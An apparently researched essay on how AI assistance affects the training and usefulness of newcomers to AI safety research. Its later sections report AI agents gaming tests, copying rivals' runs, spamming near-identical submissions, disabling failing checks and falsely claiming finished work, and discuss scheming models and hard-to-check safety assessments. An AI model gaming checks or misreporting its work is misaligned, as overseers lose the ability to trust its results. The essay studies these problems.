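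People are more likely to delegate to AI when it is easy and they are unsupervised. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for more help when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in students' mathematics practice. Since generative AI became available, students have spent less time on unsupervised problems that AI can solve, and have remembered less in supervised tests.

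Strong and motivated people may be less at risk. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had appeared on team lists for the leading international contests. People admitted to a selective safety fellowship are probably more like these contestants than like most users. The contests ban AI, though, so the lists leave out people who had let it replace their practice. The study also can't show what would happen to a typical beginner.

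### From test scores to training time

Because the training lag is a length of time, the ideal trial would teach people to a fixed standard and record how long each took, but none of these trials did this.

| Trial | Study period | Test without AI | Did it measure time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | Two lessons | Straight after each lesson | Yes, but students did not have to reach a set standard |
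| Li and colleagues | A full term | Course exams | No |
| Northcutt and colleagues | One hour | Straight after | No |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Straight after and a week later | Yes, and both groups took about as long |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice sessions at school | A later exam | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | One coding task | Straight after | Yes, for finishing the task but not for mastering the library |

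*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better figures are hard to get. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only on a small scale. AI companies' records cover far more people but don't show what they can do unaided.

The Middlebury experiment also tested what students knew beforehand, which allows a rough estimate of the time AI saved. Students without AI improved from 30.6% to 56.3% in one session, a gain of 25.7 points, while students with AI gained 32.9 points. If people learn at a steady rate, students with AI would have gained 25.7 points in 78% of the time, a saving of 22%. The same calculation with the results from a week later gives a saving of 17%. These estimates are uncertain because each test had different questions, some of them perhaps harder, and the margins of error are wide. Most people also learn fastest at the start of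 a session, which would make the saving larger.

Shen and Tamkin's data suggest a smaller time saving. The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took 12% less time. Kestin's result would imply a time saving of more than half, but only compared with going to class.

Some published conversions of test scores into schooling time give much larger figures. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI system chose the order of students' practice problems, which raised written exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations with no extra teaching time. The paper equates this with as much as six to nine months of schooling. Such estimates usually compare an effect with how much pupils' scores rise in a normal school year, so they do not mean that students finished a course months early.

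The estimate of a fifth also assumes that learners use AI fairly well. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier trials and found that students who studied with AI scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it than students who studied without AI. That is about two-thirds of the immediate gain in their own experiment. Learners in such trials vary in how well they use AI, so the gain will probably be less than a fifth in a course that gives no guidance.

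There is little evidence so far that newer models teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between short and long courses. Both versions are now old. Still, a tutor that knows more physics doesn't help a student who was already getting correct explanations, and students can delegate work to a newer model at least as easily as to an older one.

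### Which parts of alignment research this covers

The trials apply best to knowledge that somebody has already written down. A newcomer has to learn some linear algebra and probability, how neural networks train, and the main results of their field. This material is much like the content of Li and colleagues' courses, and it has right answers that a tutor can check against. Kestin told The Hechinger Report that the physics tutor seemed to help with basic homework problems but not advanced ones. That tutor used an early model, and current ones can handle far harder material.

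Experienced mentors already advise learners to use AI. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda said that junior people could get up to speed far faster with language models than they could four years earlier, and that anyone entering a field without them was making a mistake. He suggests that learners explain a technique to a model in their own words and ask for criticism. To avoid flattery, they can pretend that somebody else wrote the explanation. Learners do the thinking themselves and use the model only to check it, which is the kind of use that did well in the trials.

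Nanda has watched many beginners but has not measured how much AI helps them learn, and people often misjudge this. At the end of the Middlebury experiment, students without access to AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, but the actual effect at that stage was 3.9. Students who had just used AI guessed 3.0, so experience may correct the error.

Advice on code is more contentious. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells learners on a 30-hour research project to have AI write all of their code. It argues that taste develops only through many rounds of choosing an experiment, predicting the result and being surprised, and that a learner who spends hours on code will get through very few rounds. It advises learners to check that the code does what they intended by asking the model to summarise it, then asking questions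 until they are confident.

This could work well for somebody who can already program. If writing code takes half of each small project and AI removes nearly all of that, the learner can do almost twice as many projects in the same time. But a beginner may not be able to tell a good answer about the code from a bad one. In Shen and Tamkin's study, two people who generated code and then studied it scored 86%, while four who relied on AI to check their code scored 24%. BlueDot's method resembles both approaches. To stay closer to the first, a learner could predict what each part of the code does before asking, or write the central part of the experiment by hand.

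Researchers wait longest for feedback on whether a question was worth asking, and faster coding doesn't shorten that wait. Mentors shorten it by judging ideas before anyone has tested them. An AI system that could do this well would speed up the longest part of training and ease the shortage of mentors.

The trials comparing AI with an expert teacher of a practical skill come from surgery. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. In one, students did better on simulated operations with an AI tutor than with a human expert, and another found no significant difference. A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, found a small advantage for AI in ratings of overall performance, but rated the evidence weak because 80% of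 the weight came from one trial with critical flaws. Students with the AI tutor also found the teaching more distracting.

These results are encouraging for skills such as running a standard experiment, where the learner can quickly see what went wrong. They provide little evidence about whether AI can teach research taste. A simulator can score a practice operation immediately, but experienced researchers often disagree about which question to study. Kestin also thought AI was poor at anything that required knowing a lot about the student, and a good mentor draws on months of watching the mistakes a particular student makes.

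AI feedback on research ideas can only be as good as the model's own judgement. That judgement may already be good enough to help a beginner with small decisions, such as the next step in a project, but probably not with larger ones. Current models are bad at designing evaluations, for example, so a learner who trusted their opinion of one would be relying on poor judgement. Models will improve, but one that could teach people to choose good research questions could probably choose many of them itself, so the progress that would shorten this part of the training lag would also bring the automation date closer.

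Beginners may also get less out of AI feedback than experts. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not juniors'. Someone who can already judge a draft can learn from how the AI's version differs from their own, while a junior may just accept the AI's version.

AI could still help indirectly, by answering the simpler questions that take up mentors' time. Six of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed noticed a change in how students sought human help, and one said fewer students emailed about course logistics or came to office hours. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week could then spend more of that hour helping them choose a project.

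### How much time AI could save

An introductory reading group and a skills course together last about 13 weeks. Cutting that by a fifth would let a newcomer start their first research project two to three weeks earlier. If Kestin's result held for whole courses, the saving would be more than six weeks, but that result comes from two physics lessons, which is too little evidence to plan on.

People who start with less knowledge have more to gain. Someone who needs a year of mathematics, programming and machine learning before they can do research might save about ten weeks. If their training lag was three years, this saving would raise their expected research time before automation by about 9% in the fast case, from 0.60 to 0.65 years, and by about 1% in the slow case. An experienced engineer with a three-month lag has little left to study and would save a few days or weeks.

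Even these savings depend on how courses are scheduled. The students in Li and colleagues' trial learned more, but their terms were no shorter. An eight-week reading group or a skills course with fixed dates will take just as long when its members have better tutors. To turn faster learning into a shorter lag, programmes would have to shorten their courses or let people move on when they pass a test, which they should take without AI.

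None of the trials here supports an estimate of how much time AI saves in the later stages of training. Quicker experiments should give fellows more practice at small research decisions, which might help them become independent somewhat sooner. Learning to choose a research direction still depends on slow results and mentors' judgement, so anyone planning a career or a training programme should assume for now that it takes as long as before.

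## Do AI assistants let newcomers do useful work sooner?

AI assistants probably help newcomers make a first useful contribution sooner, at least when the work is mostly coding. They seem to save newcomers weeks rather than years, and whoever checks the work loses some of that time. There is no good evidence that newcomers now become independent sooner.

In trials that measure learning, participants lose access to the AI before the test. At work people keep it, so a trainee who understands little can still be useful if the work is sound and a mentor can check it quickly. Some people predict that AI will narrow the gap between novices and experts, because it can give novices expert knowledge. Others predict that it will widen the gap, because experts are better at telling the AI what to do and noticing when it is wrong. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research, suggests asking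 whether the tool or the person supplies the judgement. Novices should gain most if the tool does, and experts if the person does.

### Where novices catch up

The best evidence on onboarding comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support staff at a large software company that introduced a chat assistant in stages. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-3 to suggest replies based on each conversation. Staff could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

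New staff initially resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 an hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. That is at least three-quarters less time, a far larger reduction than the fifth that trials of learning suggest. People with more than a year's experience resolved no more problems with the assistant than before, and the quality of the best staff's conversations fell slightly. Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

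Customers brought many of the same problems, so the company's records already contained good answers, and the assistant could pass on the habits of the best staff. Without it, new staff had only brief weekly coaching, in which managers could comment on a few of their conversations. A research fellow who needs standard training code is in a similar position because thousands of people have written such code before, but there is no similar record of answers for a fellow who has to decide whether a surprising result is real.

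Programmers have also gained from AI in randomised trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The developers were offered the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as people typed. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%.

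Less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it. The vendor Larridin puts the gains at 21–40% for juniors and 7–16% for seniors, but notes that most differences were not statistically significant. At Microsoft, the "short tenure" group included everyone below the median tenure of two to four years, so the experiments did not measure onboarding.

### Where experienced people gain more

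In open-source software, experienced developers gained more from AI than newcomers did. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti (2026) and three co-authors trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub contributions from 2019 to 2024. When US developers went from using no AI to having it write 29% of their code, the average at the end of 2024, they made 3.6% more commits (saved batches of changes). Senior developers made 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though people new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced used it for 27%.

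The study followed the same developers over time instead of assigning AI at random, and commit counts do not measure code quality. Classifier errors also probably make the gains look too small, but they would have to be worse for juniors to explain why only seniors gained.

More recent data also show that people who know their subject do better with AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. People usually decided what to do and Claude decided how, and Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the task. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, Anthropic found verified success in about 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by everyone else. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with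 5–7% for the others.

Most of that advantage comes with an intermediate level of knowledge, which newcomers can reach long before they become senior. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic judged expertise from the session itself, for example from how precisely people gave instructions and whether they corrected Claude. A session that went badly could therefore make its user seem less expert.

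The type of tool may matter too. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied users of the coding tool Cursor. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, reports that junior developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers accepted more code from agents and more often planned before coding. The difference was modest, at a 6% higher acceptance rate for every 6.6 years of extra experience, according to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

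Seniors might accept more of the AI's code because they give better instructions, or because they can tell faster that the code is good. Interviews in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) suggest that juniors often check less. One senior engineer said that juniors point AI at a problem, accept the output if it passes the tests and move on. Another warned that an agent told to fix an error may switch off the check that caught it, and a novice might not notice. Teichman's interviewees had the same complaint about juniors.

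### METR's trials with experienced developers

A well-known trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but its result is now out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers did 246 tasks in total on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

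METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part before and by 4% for the new recruits, but either figure could be due to chance. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than these estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

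These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so the results do not apply directly to newcomers. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much time AI saves them, including a mentor's or fellow's.

### Why the results differ

Newer tools explain only part of the disagreement. Agents should favour experts because they leave more for the user to plan and check than autocomplete does, but seniors already gained more in Daniotti's data, which end in 2024, before most developers used agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found larger gains for less active developers among more than 100,000 GitHub users, in data that include the period after agents arrived. Less active developers are not necessarily less experienced, but this finding doesn't fit the simple explanation that agents mainly help experts.

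| Source | Tool | Work | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Customer support | New and less skilled staff |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Software tasks at companies | Probably less experienced developers |
| Daniotti | AI coding tools up to 2024 | Open-source Python | Senior developers |
| Anthropic | A coding agent, 2025–26 | Whatever users chose | People with at least some expertise |
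| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and agents, 2022–26 | Projects on GitHub | Less active developers |

The kind of work probably matters more. Support staff and company developers had defined tasks, and they soon found out whether a customer was satisfied or a colleague approved the change. Open-source contributors more often have to decide what is worth doing, and AI helps less with that.

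Results also depend on how easily people can tell when the AI is wrong. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 did well, below-average consultants improved by 43% with AI and above-average ones by 17%. On a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. The two kinds of task can look equally hard to someone who doesn't know the subject. Current models can do far more than GPT-4, so fewer tasks are beyond them, but those tasks are probably harder for a newcomer to recognise.

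Practice with the tools also matters. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company tried an agent over two days. They did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce solutions that worked better, partly because they had little experience with agents. By the second day, their code was closer in quality and readability to code written without AI. A newcomer who already works with agents every day may have an advantage over an older colleague.

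### How soon new engineers contribute

Company records suggest that new engineers now contribute much sooner. The usual measure is the time until a new hire's tenth pull request (a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before accepting). DX, a vendor that measures developers' productivity, has published the most data. Its *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* covers six multinationals and reports that new hires who used AI daily took 49 days, while those who did not use it took 91. In *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, Reock (2026) gives a later DX figure of 33 days from a sample of 400 companies, down from 39 days in late 2025.

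In a rough parallel to the customer-support comparison, DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?* (2025) reports that recent hires who used AI daily completed more pull requests than longer-serving developers who did not use it. Recent hires who used it only occasionally completed fewer than their longer-serving peers.

None of DX's figures come from experiments. Energetic engineers may contribute sooner and also be keener to use AI, and AI may lead people to split the same work into more pull requests. Reock concedes that the measure does not show the quality of the changes, how much rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system.

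Writing code is only part of a first contribution. In *EngThrive*, a paper on developer productivity at Microsoft, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) point out that a new hire also has to set up a computer, find their way around the code and learn how the team reviews changes. Reock credits AI with shortening this stage, since new hires can ask it about the code. The average developer spends only about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% including testing and debugging. Even a trivial first task, such as fixing a typo, led to better results later, because it made new hires go through the whole process once.

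Anthropic, an AI vendor, states in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that new engineers on one of its teams now ship real code within a week. These engineers are experienced, though, and the team's code is well organised. Their first change may also be worth less than the help they needed to make it. AI safety programmes could give fellows a similarly early start by having them rerun a small published experiment in their first week.

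### The cost to reviewers

The training lag accounts for the help a newcomer needs, and when AI lets newcomers produce more, senior colleagues usually have more work to check. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares open-source projects before and after Copilot arrived. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

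*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) also analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people. A senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* worried that reviewers tire of the volume and let through code they should have stopped. Organisers of unitaryHACK, a quantum software hackathon, found that unchecked AI submissions took up time maintainers would otherwise have spent on mentoring (*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, 2026).

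Reviewers may also undervalue what newcomers produce. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior had written it. Telling them that the author had used AI made no difference. Some of what senior engineers say about juniors and AI may therefore be prejudice, although prejudice less easily explains the fall in core developers' own output.

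### A newcomer's project, step by step

No trial seems to have timed newcomers' alignment projects with and without AI, so any estimate has to rely on other work. Suppose a fellow has a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code, and wants to know whether a little training on secure code will realign it. The times in the table below are assumptions, but the coding speed-up is based on the 140% rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found among developers using autocomplete and an agent working alongside them.

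| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and setting up | 2 | 1.5 | Learning enough to judge a plan |
| Coding and debugging | 4 | 1.7 | Deciding what the code should test |
| Running experiments | 1.5 | 1.5 | Waiting for models to train |
| Checking and interpreting | 1.5 | 2 | Ruling out mistakes and other explanations |
| Writing up | 1 | 0.5 | Making sure the evidence supports each claim |
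| Total | 10 | 7.2 | |

AI assistants can find and explain the relevant papers and get other people's code running. A newcomer still has to understand the earlier experiments well enough to see which comparison would be informative.

AI assistants shorten coding and debugging more than any other research step, but some mistakes in research code pass every test. Suppose the agent's script scores the original model instead of the retrained one. The script runs without an error, and the fellow appears to have cured the misalignment. An experienced researcher would also run the script on the untreated misaligned model. If that model looked cured too, something would be wrong with the script.

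An agent can start training runs overnight and restart any that crash, but it can't make a model train faster on the same chips. Fellows with enough computing power can run more comparisons at once, which leaves them with more results to interpret.

Checking and interpreting the results becomes the bottleneck. The retrained model may have become better behaved, or it may just refuse more questions. The improvement may also appear only on the questions used to measure it. An AI system can list such possibilities, but somebody has to decide which are serious and which further experiment would settle the matter. A newcomer will often need a mentor for this.

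AI can draft a paper quickly, but a mentor can no longer take a clear draft as a sign that the fellow understands the result, so the mentor and fellow still have to go through the argument together.

On these assumptions, AI shortens the project by 28%. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 5.5 weeks. Demirer and colleagues found a similar limit in software. Developers using the most autonomous agents made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, because people still had to review changes and decide what to release. In their model, even unlimited free code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

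The time saved probably outweighs the extra supervision. At 40 hours a week, the fellow saves 112 hours. If a senior researcher gets as much done as three trained newcomers, as assumed earlier, extra checking would cancel that saving only if it took the mentor more than 37 hours, or about five hours a week. If mentoring time rose by 12%, in line with the rounds of code review, a mentor who gives four hours a week would spend only another half an hour a week. A mentor who had to redo the analysis could easily spend more than five extra hours a week.

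If AI cut a newcomer's entire one-year lag by 28%, their expected research time before automation would rise from 1.45 to 1.64 years in the fast case. The true gain is smaller, because AI does not shorten courses with fixed dates or the wait for a fellowship place.

MATS's publication counts are consistent with a modest speed-up but do not prove one. Fellows in its seventh programme were as likely to have published as those in its sixth, although they had had about six months less. Stronger applicants or a change in what people chose to publish could also explain this. MATS could find out more by comparing publication rates at the same point in time after each programme began, such as one year.

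### Becoming independent

To work independently, a researcher has to choose questions and judge results, the parts of a project that AI shortens least. AI could still help people become independent sooner by giving them more practice. In a year of 50 working weeks, a fellow could finish about seven of these projects instead of five, and would see more often whether a choice had worked out. The fellow would get real practice if they made the choices themselves, as Claude Code users seem to. *Who the Agent Rewards* found that these users made about 70% of the planning decisions.

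But people can finish more projects without understanding them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study, found that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding, and developers in Shen and Tamkin's study also learned less when AI wrote their code. Open-source projects have traditionally set aside easy problems for newcomers to learn on, but *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* warns that agents could take these over. It recommends giving newcomers time to debug with a mentor and following an AI-assisted contribution with a task they do without AI.

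Faster onboarding is therefore weak evidence of faster progress towards independence. Houck and colleagues report that by a new hire's tenth pull request, Microsoft has a better than even chance of predicting their coding output over the next two years. Much of the data, which spans several years, predates agents that can write a whole pull request, so the relationship may weaken. Coding output is also a poor guide to whether someone can run a research project alone. No study has yet recorded whether AI helps newcomers reach that stage sooner, so the earlier guess of one to three years for technically strong entrants still looks reasonable.

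## Can newcomers stay useful as AI systems improve?

AI will probably overtake newcomers who mainly learn to run well-specified experiments, perhaps within two years of when they start. The field will need people longer for choosing questions, designing evaluations and checking results. But most of the evidence for this supports keeping experts, and nobody seems to have tested whether newcomers can do this work well after a year or two of training.

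AI progress gives newcomers better tutors and assistants, but it also raises the skill bar, which is the level of skill above which a person still adds something that AI systems cannot do more cheaply. A newcomer can get better at research every month and still fall further below the bar if the bar rises faster.

### The dispute over who can keep up

In March 2026, readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued about how many newcomers would permanently lag behind AI. One commenter guessed that half of the next year's entrants would, and described them as below "intelligence escape velocity". This commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028 and favoured putting less effort into programmes for beginners now.

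The commenter gave no calculation for the figure of half. In the fast case, a recruit with a three-year lag brings a net gain of only 0.10 newcomer-years after subtracting mentoring. If half of these recruits never contributed, the average would be a net loss of 0.20. Recruits with a one-year lag would still bring an average net gain of about 0.5. Programmes could do better by picking the recruits who will contribute, but MATS has had limited success in predicting which applicants will do well.

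Not everyone accepted the argument, even for research. One person replied that field-building attracts the smartest people, who will have been using the models to improve themselves. The same person added that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, especially when models can fill gaps in a person's knowledge.

Fellowship records support the point about experience. The point about models is weaker, because the trials of AI assistants compared people who had AI with people who did not. Testing whether a newcomer is above the skill bar would require comparing a newcomer who has AI with the same AI working alone or after a few minutes of instruction from a mentor. A newcomer may get three times as much done with an agent, but if the agent would have done as much alone, the newcomer has added nothing. Anthropic's August study came close to this comparison when it found that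 experienced researchers' ideas did not measurably help agents working on well-studied faults.

A later commenter agreed that five years was unnecessary but predicted that people will soon need some minimum of context on AI safety. Without it, the commenter argued, their job will consist of managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could do. This leaves a narrower disagreement about how much context is enough and whether a newcomer can acquire it in time.

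One commenter considered the whole argument beside the point, saying that most of the field's impact comes from helping others understand AI, and some from building tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The person who replied conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but said that people who can't contribute to research will find it harder to advance because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them.

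In a mentored fellowship, the mentor gives advice partly in exchange for getting a research project done. If an AI agent can do the project for a few dollars an hour, a mentor who mainly wants results will use the agent. Newcomers could then lose their route into the field while it still needs the judgement they would have developed. Programmes could respond by paying mentors to teach, instead of relying on fellows' work to motivate them.

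One commenter expected much more funding for AI safety, partly from donors at Anthropic, and thought the bottleneck would become finding good people to spend it on. But funders can also spend money on computing power for AI agents, so more funding would not necessarily create demand for people who fall short of the field's standards.

### How fast the bar is rising

METR's latest 50% time horizon is about one working week and is doubling every 3.6 months. The table extends that trend to give a rough comparison between AI progress and a newcomer's, and includes a slower case where doubling takes twice as long. The last column is a guess at what a newcomer might be working on, based on the length of typical programmes.

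| Time from now | Task length at the current pace | Task length at half the pace | A newcomer's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 weeks | 1.8 weeks | A first fellowship project of ten weeks |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks | An extension project of six months |
| 2 years | 2 working years | 10 weeks | A project of about a year, with some supervision |
| 3 years | 20 working years | 32 weeks | An independent project of a year or more |

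If AI keeps improving at its current pace, it overtakes the newcomer between the first and second year, but if it improves half as fast, the newcomer is still ahead after three years. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the exact length of the tasks AI can finish today.

In one way, the table makes newcomers' prospects look better than they are, because METR measures tasks by how long they take somebody with the right skills. An expert might need only three weeks for a project that takes a first-time fellow ten. But somebody still has to notice when a system that succeeds half the time has failed. The figure of 20 working years assumes ten more doublings of a trend that may not last, so it is best read as "longer than anything one person would take on alone".

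A more serious problem is that the time horizon doesn't measure the work of deciding which tasks are worth doing and what would count as success, because somebody has already made those decisions for METR's tasks.

Choosing projects well becomes more valuable as the rest of research gets faster. Suppose that one in five possible projects is worth doing, and that an experienced researcher picks a worthwhile project half the time. If the team can run one project a month, the researcher's judgement adds 0.3 useful results a month compared with choosing at random. If AI agents can run 20 projects a month, it adds six useful results a month.

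Human judgement adds that much only while AI chooses projects badly. If an AI system picks a worthwhile project 45% of the time, the experienced researcher adds one useful result in 20 projects. A newcomer who gets it right 40% of the time would make things worse by overruling the system. The value of human judgement depends on how many projects the agents can run and how much better the person is than the AI at choosing them. The number of projects is growing quickly, but the person's advantage is probably shrinking, since models have been getting better at choosing the next step in a project. An expert's value could rise for several years before it falls, while a newcomer might never improve on the AI's choices.

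### Why safety assessments are hard to automate

The fullest argument that alignment research will go on needing good judgement comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute. They set aside the danger that AI agents might deliberately sabotage the research, and argue that automating it could go badly wrong even without sabotage:

1. The research has to lead to an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
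2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to let the model loose and see what it does. Researchers use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much each one reveals about the model's behaviour in real use.
3. They then have to combine many results whose errors are related.
4. People are systematically bad at both tasks. Agents that learn from people's approval learn to produce work that looks right to them, so the errors that remain are the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice.
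5. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. In alignment, developers might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

Research could therefore pass extensive human checks, show that a model is safe, and still be catastrophically wrong.

The third step is the least obvious, but a hypothetical example shows how much it can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and then ten studies all conclude that it isn't. Each study would always clear a harmless model but would wrongly clear a scheming one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about one in ten million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption and would have cleared any model, the chance of scheming is still about 9%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would not lower it. A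 person who tested the assumption and reduced the chance that it was false to 1% would lower the chance of scheming to about 1%.

Human research has this problem too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, for which they had no good evidence, until experiments and a new theory forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI. Copies of one model share the same training and may make the same mistakes. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. They will also make some mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model.

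Many AI errors are still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A reviewer who knows that a task is impossible can see at once that something is wrong, but a reviewer of a safety assessment has no known answer to compare it with.

This argument doesn't quite support training many more people to check AI research, because the argument relies on human judgement being unreliable, and a beginner's judgement is presumably no better than an expert's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training human judges carefully, but they expect this to be insufficient.

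Their main hope is to train agents to do the hard tasks reliably. One way is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and learn to predict when the skill will carry over. Another is scalable oversight, which includes breaking a difficult judgement into parts that people can assess. Both have unsolved problems, which give researchers plenty to work on now. If the work succeeds, though, people will be needed less to judge the results, and newcomers who work on these methods will have helped bring automation sooner.

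### Which research people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. In the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. The easiest to evaluate is work that aims to raise a number. Next comes ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The hardest is conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to run and the main way to assess an argument is to think about it. Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, which suggests that thinking about an argument doesn't do much to settle whether it is right.

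Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first. AI agents could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI research, and people could use the best evaluation methods to automate conceptual work safely. If this works, people will be needed longest for conceptual research, which also takes newcomers the longest to learn.

People can evaluate research by looking for errors in it or by asking who produced it and how. They usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith points out that evidence of this may be harder to get for an AI system, so people may have to check its results more strictly than a colleague's.

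Newcomers may have a better chance of learning to examine how an AI did its work than of learning to judge a conceptual argument about superintelligence, which requires deep knowledge of the field. For example, to notice that an agent submitted almost the same file ten times, they need to know what the agent was supposed to be doing and how to read its logs.

Trained people could stay useful even after AI matches the best human researchers. Carlsmith separates that milestone from "hand-off", the point when people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Between the two, people might watch the work as it comes out and step in only when they see a problem, possibly even when the AI is far better at research than they are. But companies might not employ people to do this, because human review may make them slower than their competitors.

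Trained people would also be useful before then. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback, and Carlsmith thinks this shortage could hold back automation. People who can write good examples or grade what the agents produce would help fix it, though a beginner's grades would be worth much less than an expert's.

### What went wrong in real runs

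Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has studied in detail how AI agents do alignment research. In each run, four to six Claude agents work on one task for about 16 hours. They submit a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and a hidden test scores each one for a public leaderboard. The researchers also copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it is trying to do. Another model rates, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's aims match what the researchers wanted.

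The first task was to teach a model sets of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The copied conversations showed otherwise. One agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor's. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and was optimising directly for the hidden one. A third had decided the hidden scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

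The cheating didn't spoil the run as a whole, but the researcher missed it despite knowing exactly what the task was for. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run will ask their AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

In the second run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that would survive further training. They soon reached the maximum score and had nothing left to compete for. They then invented harder tests, used these to improve their methods, and succeeded. A repeat of the run with one fewer agent went similarly. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of its three case studies.

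In this run, agents replaced a poor test with better ones without being told to, although models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. This is evidence against relying on evaluation design to remain a job for people. But the agents were making an existing test more difficult, which is easier than deciding what to test. Somebody also had to confirm that the new tests were sensible, and this got difficult as the agents' descriptions of their work became harder and harder to understand.

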